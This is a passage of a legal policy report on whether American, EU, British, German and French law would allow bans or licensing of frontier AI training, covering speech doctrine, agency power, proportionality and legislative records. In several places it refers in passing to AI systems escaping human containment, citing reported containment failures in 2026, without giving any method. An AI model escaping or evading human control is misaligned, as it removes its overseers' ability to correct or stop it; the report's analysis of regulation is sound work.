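When a law restricts speech, a court must decide how strictly to review it. A law that depends on the topic or viewpoint of the speech faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Mark and Scher give the example of a ban on cannabis images in public service announcements, which depends on content, unlike a ban on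 broadcasting any public service announcement after 10 p.m.

Some AI rules depend on content, such as a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, while others, such as a limit on training operations, do not. Mark and Scher warn that courts might apply strict scrutiny to compulsory safety tests because the tests examine text.

Even then, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as a precedent. An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law that prohibited this, reasoning that any help frees an organisation's resources for violence. It did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

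A government acting on a forecast about AI would rely heavily on *Holder*. But both organisations in that case had a record of killing people, and no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find the danger of such an escape too abstract, and think AI-assisted biological weapons are a closer parallel to the case.

### Why licences fare better than publication bans

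Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone has heard it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War and lost. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, and lawyers have treated his words as the test ever since.

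The government met that test once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked it, reasoning that a nuclear war would end free speech too. A newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could review the ruling.

A law classifying AI research would probably fail this test. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that the government knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while nobody had shown comparable destruction by AI. The containment failures that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence. But those failures did not cause irreparable damage on a national scale, so the lawyers would still need to persuade a judge of the danger of a future system.

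The government has a stronger case if it requires people to apply for permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's procedure but explained how a state could license films lawfully. Drawing on this and later cases, Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These limit the harm from a bad decision because an applicant can quickly ask a court to correct it. Courts relax these requirements if a licensing law is content-neutral.

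The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is open to legal challenge on this point. It has no fixed end date, and a developer has no refusal to appeal until the department that decides applications is ready to receive them. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a deadline after which a developer could take its application directly to a court.

### A training ban in court

Suppose Congress enacts the one-sentence ban described earlier, with prison for anyone who trains a model using more than 10^27 operations, and a developer sues. The judge could avoid deciding whether training is speech by assuming that it is and asking whether the ban is constitutional anyway. The Supreme Court did this in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where it upheld the TikTok law under intermediate scrutiny.

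The statute applies regardless of content because it counts operations, so it treats a model of protein structures the same as a chatbot. The developer would reply that limiting the means of speech limits speech, and could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The justices also objected that an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying the tax, and a compute threshold would likewise affect only a few large companies. But Minnesota had no good reason to single out the press, whereas Congress would have a good reason to single out the largest training runs if it believed that the danger grows with a model's size.

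The developer could also call the ban a prior restraint. Mark and Scher warn that an outright prohibition on development comes close to one, but they are probably too cautious about a plain criminal statute. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders that forbid communications in advance. Under a criminal statute, prosecutors instead have to prove to a jury that someone has already broken the law. The developer's argument would be stronger against an injunction ordering a particular company not to publish a particular model.

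That leaves intermediate scrutiny. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive method under this standard, which weakens the developer's likely argument that strict containment rules could achieve the same thing. The government does need evidence, which Congress could provide by holding hearings and recording its findings before the vote. With that record, the ban would probably survive.

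Under strict scrutiny, a court would be about as likely to strike down the limit as to uphold it. The developer could argue that the limit covers harmless scientific models and misses dangerous ones trained with slightly less computing. The second argument would grow stronger every year as training became more efficient, so an outdated threshold is a legal weakness as well as a practical one.

This reasoning favours the compute limit in the Sanders-Casar bill over its list of forbidden traits. Two of the traits, deceiving humans and helping to design weapons, concern what a model tells people, so banning them invites strict scrutiny. AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* argues that courts should consider a rule's purpose and its effect on speech. Under that approach, Congress could defend even these bans as limits on dangerous conduct, but it would have to explain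 each one.

A developer might not need to win its case, because training can go on for months if a judge suspends the ban while the lawsuit continues. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such orders to protecting those who sued. This limit does little to help the government, because there are so few frontier developers and each can afford its own lawsuit.

### Vagueness, property and delegated power

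A criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves prosecutors to decide that case by case. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Sanders-Casar bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would require a similar guess about systems that do not exist. The bill's recklessness requirement reduces the problem somewhat, because the government would have to prove that defendants knew of the risk, but a numerical limit would avoid most of it.

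The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. On this subject, Mark and Scher say only that money already spent on a model might support a claim. The old cases favour the government. Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, and in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery had been legal when he built it. Modern courts weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

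A company that had not yet begun a training run would have a weak claim for compensation, especially if it could use its data centres for something else. A company ordered to destroy models it had built legally would have a stronger claim. If a claim succeeded, the government would normally have to pay the company, but the ban would stay in force. Congress might still hesitate to risk having to pay many billions of dollars.

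Taking away a company's licence also raises a question of fair procedure. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing that considered fault before suspending the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. Mark and Scher point out that in 1908 the Court allowed Chicago officials to seize rotten food before holding a hearing. An agency could probably shut down a dangerous model before a hearing too, if it had evidence that the danger was immediate.

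Congress can also leave details to an agency if it gives an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court even allowed an official to help define crimes, upholding a law that let the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of illegal ones. Congress could therefore let a department lower a compute threshold without another vote, if the statute said what evidence the department must consider.

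### Why a ban needs a new statute

No existing agency has clear authority to impose a ban. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the agency push the country from coal to other sources of electricity.

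*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) removed another source of agency power. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that claimed an old trade or consumer protection law bans frontier training would have to persuade judges that its reading was correct. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question, and they conclude that Congress must act.

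The Supreme Court has since become less united about the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law. Six justices voted against the tariffs, but only three relied on the doctrine. Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Del Terzo, in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026), considers its future far from settled.

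That uncertainty does little to help an agency. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so an agency could avoid the doctrine and still lose. In the part of the opinion that only three justices supported, Chief Justice Roberts also wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026).

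Even with a new statute, an agency that has to write rules works slowly. Mark and Scher set out the usual steps for an important rule:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| White House budget office reviews the proposed rule | Up to 90 days |
| Public comments on it | 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule |
| Agency answers the comments and drafts the final rule | No fixed limit |
| Budget office reviews the final rule | Up to 90 days |

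With 60 days for comments and no time for drafting, this adds up to 240 days, or about eight months. The computing needed for a given level of AI performance would halve in that time, according to the 2024 estimate led by Epoch AI. If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs separate approval, which can take 208 days of preparation and notices, followed by a 60-day review. The agency can do some of that work while it makes the rule.

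An agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. A 2012 government survey found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts read the exception narrowly, and one judge blocked the federal Covid mask mandate for public transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures in advance. Alternatively, Congress could put the first threshold in the statute and let the agency write rules only for later changes.

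Congress also has less control than it once had over who runs such an agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception.

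This ruling would not affect the Sanders-Casar department, since a president can already dismiss cabinet members. But it rules out the obvious alternative, an expert commission whose members a hostile president could not remove. A ban written into the statute is harder for a president to weaken than a licensing system because no official can approve a training run that the statute forbids, though the president could still tell prosecutors not to prosecute violations.

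### What the executive can do now

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the federal government's existing powers and concluded that they could not add up to a full licensing system. Several of them could still restrict a developer.

| Power | What it lets the executive do | Why it falls short of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals | American staff can keep training models |
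| Defense Production Act | Demand information and put defence orders first | Congress designed it to secure supplies, not to restrict products |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings linked to a foreign threat | It exempts much information and communication |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency | Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use it |
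| Consumer protection law | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | It depends on how a company treats its customers |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy a product, or set conditions for buying it | It covers only work for the government |

Export controls can lead a company to withdraw an AI model entirely, as happened in June 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, without success. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, by the company's account, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

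In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but incomplete. Export law covers model weights fairly clearly. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and officials have not traditionally treated such use as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the law did not already cover it.

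Reddie (2026), in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, reported that the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again two weeks after the letter. The episode shows that the executive can take a finished model off the market in an afternoon, but not that it can stop a company from training the next one, since the reported order restricted who could have access.

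The letter came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had pressed for the disclaimer. The letter does not contradict the order, because the disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up voluntary testing. Another section, in the text the White House issued, preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The order therefore prevents officials from turning the voluntary scheme into a licensing system but leaves export controls untouched.

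A major developer can decline to take part in the scheme, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies. A later president could replace the order in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI. But a new order could not create a licensing power without a statute to support it.

The other dispute with Anthropic tested the government's power as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered its products removed within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

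Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also found that the statute in her case applied only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not to enforcing the terms of a contract in good faith.

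In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The second statute covers a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met that description, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter. They also found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had caused the exclusion, and that a hearing after the exclusion was enough. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the ruling would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

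The two courts differed partly over why the Pentagon had acted, but much of the difference came from a few words in the statutes. This suggests that judges will enforce broad language even against a company they consider well-intentioned, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a ban. But procurement power alone does little to slow frontier development. The Washington judges noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it.

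## What European constitutional law allows

Hardly anyone doubts that Congress can regulate an industry of this size, so a developer in the United States would challenge a ban mainly for violating its rights. In the European Union, the first dispute would be over whether the EU had the power to pass a ban. The EU may act only where its treaties authorise it, and they give it no general power to stop dangerous technologies, so legislators would have to justify a ban as a measure for the EU's internal market. The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that justification for bans on menthol cigarettes and semi-automatic guns, and would probably accept it for a ban on frontier AI that covered the sale of models as well as their training.

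Legal scholars have written about how the EU regulates AI, but hardly any have asked whether it could forbid frontier training. Marusvić (2025), in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, argues that with the AI Act the EU moved from opening a common market to building a regulated one. Hacker (2026) examines how data protection, copyright and the AI Act govern the training of models. The best guide to whether the EU could ban frontier training is a series of court judgments about tobacco, guns and animal feed.

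### The power to ban

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws to make the internal market work better. The AI Act is based on this article and another on data protection, as *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set limits on Article 114 in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), after Germany challenged a 1998 directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The Court annulled the whole directive, holding that the article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law must genuinely improve how the market works, and if it aims to prevent future trade barriers, those barriers must be likely. The EU could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, which cross borders and which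 more and more countries were likely to restrict, but not on posters, parasols and ashtrays, because that did nothing to help trade in those products.

Bans on products have fared better in court. In *Poland v. EU* (2016), a challenge to the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes, the judges held that harmonisation may include "provisionally or definitively prohibiting the marketing of a product". Some countries had lists of forbidden flavours and others had no rules, so a common ban removed a difference between national laws.

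Delhomme argues in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court* that this reasoning is unconvincing, since a ban cannot ease trade in something that nobody may sell. The article discusses a 2018 judgment on snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, which the EU bans everywhere except Sweden. Delhomme's criticism is sound, but the judges have allowed product bans since 2004 and show no sign of changing their minds.

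A ban on training fits Article 114 less easily. A company that trains a model in its own data centre and uses it only internally does not sell it, so its lawyers would compare the ban to the one on tobacco advertising on ashtrays. The EU could cite *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), in which the judges upheld a directive that stopped most private citizens from acquiring or possessing certain semi-automatic guns. The tobacco advertising judgment also lets the EU add rules that do not themselves help trade, if they stop people from evading rules that do. The EU could therefore defend a ban on training as a way to stop companies from evading a ban on sales.

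The EU could also argue that different national laws would distort competition. In the advertising case, the judges accepted that some sports events had moved because certain countries banned tobacco sponsorship and others allowed it. If France banned large training runs and Ireland did not, AI companies might move for the same reason. But the EU would have to show that such differences were likely. A serious bill in the French or German parliament would therefore strengthen the legal case for an EU ban, even if the bill never passed.

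The safest method would be to amend the AI Act. The judges assessed the 2017 gun rules together with the 1991 directive that they amended, and held that the EU may adapt a market law to new dangers, although the Czech government had argued that the new rules were about security rather than trade. The AI Act already forbids some uses of AI, and in July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators used Article 114 for that amendment too. A ban on frontier models would be a much bigger change, but it would also amend an accepted market law.

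If Article 114 failed as a legal basis, the EU could turn to Article 352, which lets it pursue treaty aims when no other article gives it the power to do so. Article 352 requires a unanimous Council, so one government could block the ban.

### Subsidiarity and national security

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act only when member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Subsidiarity would be a weak ground for challenging an EU ban. Delhomme explains that only the EU can harmonise national laws, so a market measure passes the test almost automatically. A scientific report behind the snus ban suggested that the product's effect on quitting smoking varied with culture, which was a reason to let each country decide, but the ban survived. That argument would not apply to frontier AI, because a model that escaped control could cross borders in seconds.

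National security is a more important limit. The Treaty on European Union leaves it to each member state. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU could hardly forbid the French army to train a model. Private companies would have more trouble claiming the exclusion. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when Britain made telecoms companies pass data to its intelligence agencies, because the duty fell on private firms. A company training a model under contract for a defence ministry would fall between these cases, and a developer might seek such a contract in the hope of avoiding a ban.

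### The rights a ban would restrict

A developer could cite several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against a ban. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, but only weakly. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster to share clips of football matches for almost nothing, and said that governments may restrict business in many ways for the public good.

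Article 13 of the EU Charter, which protects scientific research and academic freedom, offers a stronger basis for challenging a ban. In 2020 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had violated it with a law that drove the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest. But a ban that applied only above a high compute threshold would leave nearly all university research unaffected. A company's laboratory could also claim to be doing research, though its commercial purpose would make the claim less sympathetic.

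Whether code is speech matters less in Europe than in the United States, because Article 52 of the Charter applies much the same test to restrictions on expression as to restrictions on the other rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a genuine public aim and be proportionate. A ban on the largest training runs would leave companies free to build and sell smaller models, so the dispute would be about proportionality.

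Under Article 17, a government that takes property must pay fair compensation, but it need not pay when it only regulates how owners use their property. The gun directive let member states allow existing owners to keep their weapons, so the Court of Justice found that the EU had not expropriated anyone. It also found that forbidding future purchases only stopped people from becoming owners. By the same reasoning, a ban on future training would not take a developer's property, but an order to delete an existing model probably would. American law leads to a similar result.

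The Court of Justice has also tolerated some imprecise wording. When Poland argued that the menthol law's phrase "characterising flavour" was too vague, the Court accepted the phrase because the law defined it and gave the Commission procedures for deciding doubtful cases. The Court preferred this approach to a fixed list of flavours, which manufacturers could quickly get around. The ruling is encouraging for a compute threshold that the Commission can lower, although the treaties let legislators delegate only non-essential matters. Judges would also demand more precision for an offence punishable by prison than they did for the menthol law.

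### A training ban and the proportionality test

If the EU adopted the one-sentence ban discussed earlier, on training a model with more than 10^27 operations, judges would first ask whether it had a legitimate aim. Preventing a catastrophe clearly qualifies, since the gun judgment recognised public security as an aim that a market law can serve.

The judges would then ask whether the ban was suitable, meaning that it could contribute to that aim. A developer would object that companies in America and China would carry on. Poland made a similar objection to the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes, arguing that smokers could switch to ordinary ones. The Council and the Commission expected the menthol ban to reduce cigarette consumption by only 0.5 to 0.8% over five years, and the judges still upheld it. A European AI ban would therefore not have to end the danger worldwide to be suitable.

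A ban on training would have to be reasonably consistent, however. If Europeans could still use American models above the threshold, a judge might doubt that the ban protected them. A law that also forbade companies to supply such models in Europe would avoid this objection and have a firmer basis in Article 114.

A ban must also be necessary, meaning that legislators must choose the least burdensome measure if several would work equally well. Poland suggested a higher minimum age and health warnings for menthol cigarettes, but the judges found that these would work less well than a ban. In the gun case, some studies recommended better cooperation between police forces, but as an addition to stricter gun laws. A developer who proposed compulsory containment instead of a ban would face the same objection, and the EU could cite the escapes of summer 2026 as evidence that containment fails.

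Licensing of the kind Aguirre proposes would be harder to dismiss as an alternative, because it could protect the public as effectively as a ban. To defend a flat ban, the EU would have to argue that no authority can yet tell which projects are safe. That argument is plausible today, but better safety tests would weaken it.

Exemptions would help a training ban in court, since the judges gave weight to the gun directive's exemptions for museums, collectors and target shooters. The ban could exempt scientific models, but it would no longer be fully self-executing if developers needed permission to use the exemption.

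Finally, the law's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim. Under the menthol judgment, legislators must consider whether that aim justifies "even substantial negative economic consequences for certain operators". A ban on training alone would cost Europe relatively little, because few frontier developers are based there. A ban on supply would cost hospitals, software firms and other customers much more. Extending the law to supply would therefore make it harder to defend on cost, although easier to defend on suitability. The EU could reduce the cost by applying the ban only to future models.

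The judges allow legislators wide discretion on complex political and technical questions, and annul a measure as disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. According to the press release *The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic* (2019), they can accept a law passed without the usual impact assessment if the situation requires it and legislators have enough other information. Legislators could therefore pass an emergency ban without an impact assessment, but they would still need to collect evidence.

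### Banning something before the danger is certain

European law allows action against an uncertain danger more readily than American law does. Under the precautionary principle, the EU may restrict something before scientists have established whether the risk is real or how serious it is.

The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin. Another group of experts planned to report on resistance in mid-1999, but the Council did not wait.

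Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin according to *Precautionary Principle*, sued, arguing that the EU had misjudged the risk and misused the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance, the lower EU court, rejected all its claims in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). But the court held that legislators may not act on pure conjecture and must assess the science as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. If they reject their own experts' advice, they must give reasons backed by evidence of comparable quality.

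The containment failures of 2026 show that the danger from AI is more than pure conjecture. They do not prove that a more capable model could escape permanently, but the precautionary principle is meant for cases without such proof. The evidence against virginiamycin was stronger in one respect, because scientists could already measure resistance in bacteria. A court would probably uphold an AI ban that followed a careful assessment, especially if the ban was temporary and legislators had to review it as evidence improved.

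The snus judgment extends the principle to uncertainty about a policy's effects. The manufacturer Swedish Match argued that snus could help smokers quit. Delhomme recounts that the judges accepted that snus was less harmful than smoking, but found it uncertain whether lifting the ban would help smokers or create new users. They left the decision on the ban to the legislature. Judges would probably do the same if a developer argued that frontier models would cure diseases.

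Pfizer had also asked for the ban to be suspended during the lawsuit. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in June 1999 that the lower court's president had refused, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. The final judgment came more than three years later. An American developer might be able to keep training while its case continued, but a European one would probably have to stop, and its model would be obsolete by the time it won.

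### Britain, Germany and France

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. In 2007 Britain's highest court rejected hunters' human rights claims against the ban on hunting with dogs. A developer that lost in Britain could go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can award compensation but cannot annul a law. The court ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners violated their rights, but Parliament left the statute in place.

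This protection covers only what Parliament itself enacts. In January 2010 the Supreme Court quashed Treasury orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists, because the 1946 statute under which they were made did not clearly authorise such a drastic step. Parliament restored the freezes by statute about two weeks later. A compute threshold set by a minister would therefore be easier to challenge than one that Parliament wrote into the ban itself, though a Parliament that supported the threshold could quickly restore it by statute.

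The definition of superintelligence in Sobel's bill covers an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by displacing or subverting human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A British court could not strike down a crime for being defined so loosely, as an American court might. But British judges tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so a prosecution might still fail.

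German judges have much more power, because the Federal Constitutional Court can void a statute. The constitution, the Basic Law, protects scientific research without listing any grounds for restricting it. Only another constitutional value can justify a restriction, and the state's duty to protect life is one. In 2010 the court upheld strict controls on genetically modified crops, holding that legislators had a special duty of care while scientists remained unsure of the long-term effects. It also let parliament phase out nuclear power, though it required compensation for some losses. A German ban would have a good chance of surviving if parliament itself decided the main points.

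In France, 60 members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council to review a bill before the president signs it. Since 2010 companies have also been able to challenge a law already in force. In 2011 France passed a short statute that banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, and cancelled permits that depended on it. The American company Schuepbach Energy lost its permits and sued, but the council upheld the law in 2013. The statute is close to what supporters of a simple AI ban want, since it banned a named method without creating a licensing agency.

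Two later French decisions bear on the objection that AI training would move abroad. France had banned food containers made with the chemical bisphenol A. In 2015 the council upheld the ban on selling them in France but struck down the ban on making and exporting them, because other countries would go on selling them. A developer could make the same argument against a ban on training. In 2020, however, the council let France forbid companies to produce certain pesticides for export, accepting that legislators may consider harm abroad. The 2020 decision makes a training ban easier to defend, particularly since an escaped model could harm France from anywhere.

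### Whether one member state can go further than the AI Act

Germany and France would face an earlier obstacle, because EU law may bar them from passing a ban. According to the AI Act's first introductory paragraph, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. A country that banned the sale of a compliant model would almost certainly break EU law. National judges would have to disregard the ban, as American judges disregard a preempted state law.

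A ban on training alone has better prospects. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and it exempts much of the earlier research and development. A government could argue that the EU has left the regulation of training to its member states. *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*, another case about the tobacco directive, supports this argument, because the judges let countries add packaging rules on points the directive had not harmonised. The word "development" in the AI Act's introduction weakens the argument, but such introductions are not binding. The Commission could also argue that the act's duties for the largest models already govern how companies develop them. The outcome is uncertain, and a government would have to prepare for years of litigation.

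The treaty's exception for stricter national laws offers little help to a country that wants to ban frontier AI development. To introduce a new rule in a harmonised area, a country must have new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and show that the problem is specific to that country. Upper Austria tried to use the exception to ban genetically modified crops, but the Commission refused. The Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 because the region had not shown that its situation was unusual. A country trying to ban superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because the danger is not specific to any country.

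The EU could solve the problem by amending the AI Act to let willing countries ban large training runs without persuading the rest. It did something similar in 2015, when it let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on their territory, even crops the EU had approved.

### The grounds of challenge compared

The table shows the estimated strength of each argument against a national or EU-wide statute that banned training above a compute threshold. Except for the first row, the Berlin column applies only if the AI Act leaves room for a German statute.

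| Argument against the ban | Washington | Brussels | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature lacks the power | Weak | Strong if the law covers only training | None | Fairly strong, because of the AI Act |
| The ban restricts speech or research | Moderate; strong against a ban on publishing | Weak | Weak; judges can only declare a conflict | Moderate, because research has special protection |
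| Milder rules would be enough | Weak, unless strict scrutiny applies | Moderate, especially if licensing could work | Weak | Moderate |
| Nobody has proved the danger | Moderate | Weak after a careful assessment | Weak | Weak |
| An official set the threshold without clear authority | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

Given these differences, a ban passed by Congress would be safest if it limited only training. The EU should also restrict the sale of models, because that gives it the clearest authority to act. Britain can choose almost any wording, as long as Parliament puts the threshold in the Act itself.

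## Bills and votes: the record of Congress, the American states and the British Parliament

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law restricting frontier AI development. Since January 2025 Congress has enacted one notable AI prohibition, a short criminal statute against fake intimate images. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but these require disclosure and leave training legal. Judging by this record, a bill's chances depend much more on who would lose from it than on how simple it is.

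### How many AI bills become law

AI bills rarely get through Congress. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 221 of them in 2024, up from 171 in 2023, and only four passed both chambers. State legislatures enact a much larger share, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports similar figures for 2025 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies. For comparison, congress.wiki's *Legislation of the 119th Congress* (2026), an unofficial tracker, covers federal bills on every subject.

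| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, AI, 2024 | 221 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Congress, all subjects, 16 months from January 2025 | 14,757 | 83 | 0.6% |
| States, AI, 2024 (MultiState) | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| States, AI, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| States, AI, 2025 (CCIA) | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |

The federal share for AI is low, but higher than the share for bills in general. This comparison is rough because many of the 14,757 bills were still pending. Members of Congress introduce many bills only to publicise an idea, so the failure of one AI bill is weak evidence that Congress dislikes its contents.

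The totals also vary by source. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports 159 state AI laws for 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 150, because it includes only laws whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence". In all these totals, a law on AI lessons for small businesses counts the same as a ban. The totals can also omit AI provisions inside large bills such as the annual defence act.

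In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted neither a broad power to regulate AI nor a broad prohibition on it. Little had changed by 3 August 2026, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills, listed one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed two bills to help small businesses use AI that had passed only the House, and one to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue that had passed only the Senate. None of these measures would restrict a frontier developer.

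### Why Congress stalls

Public warnings from the AI industry's own leaders did not lead to a vote in Congress in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House had one week left before its election break. Speaker Mike Johnson said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its lead over China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action to slow development. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quoted both men and reported that Republicans disagreed among themselves, while Democrats seemed content to wait for the majority they expected to win.

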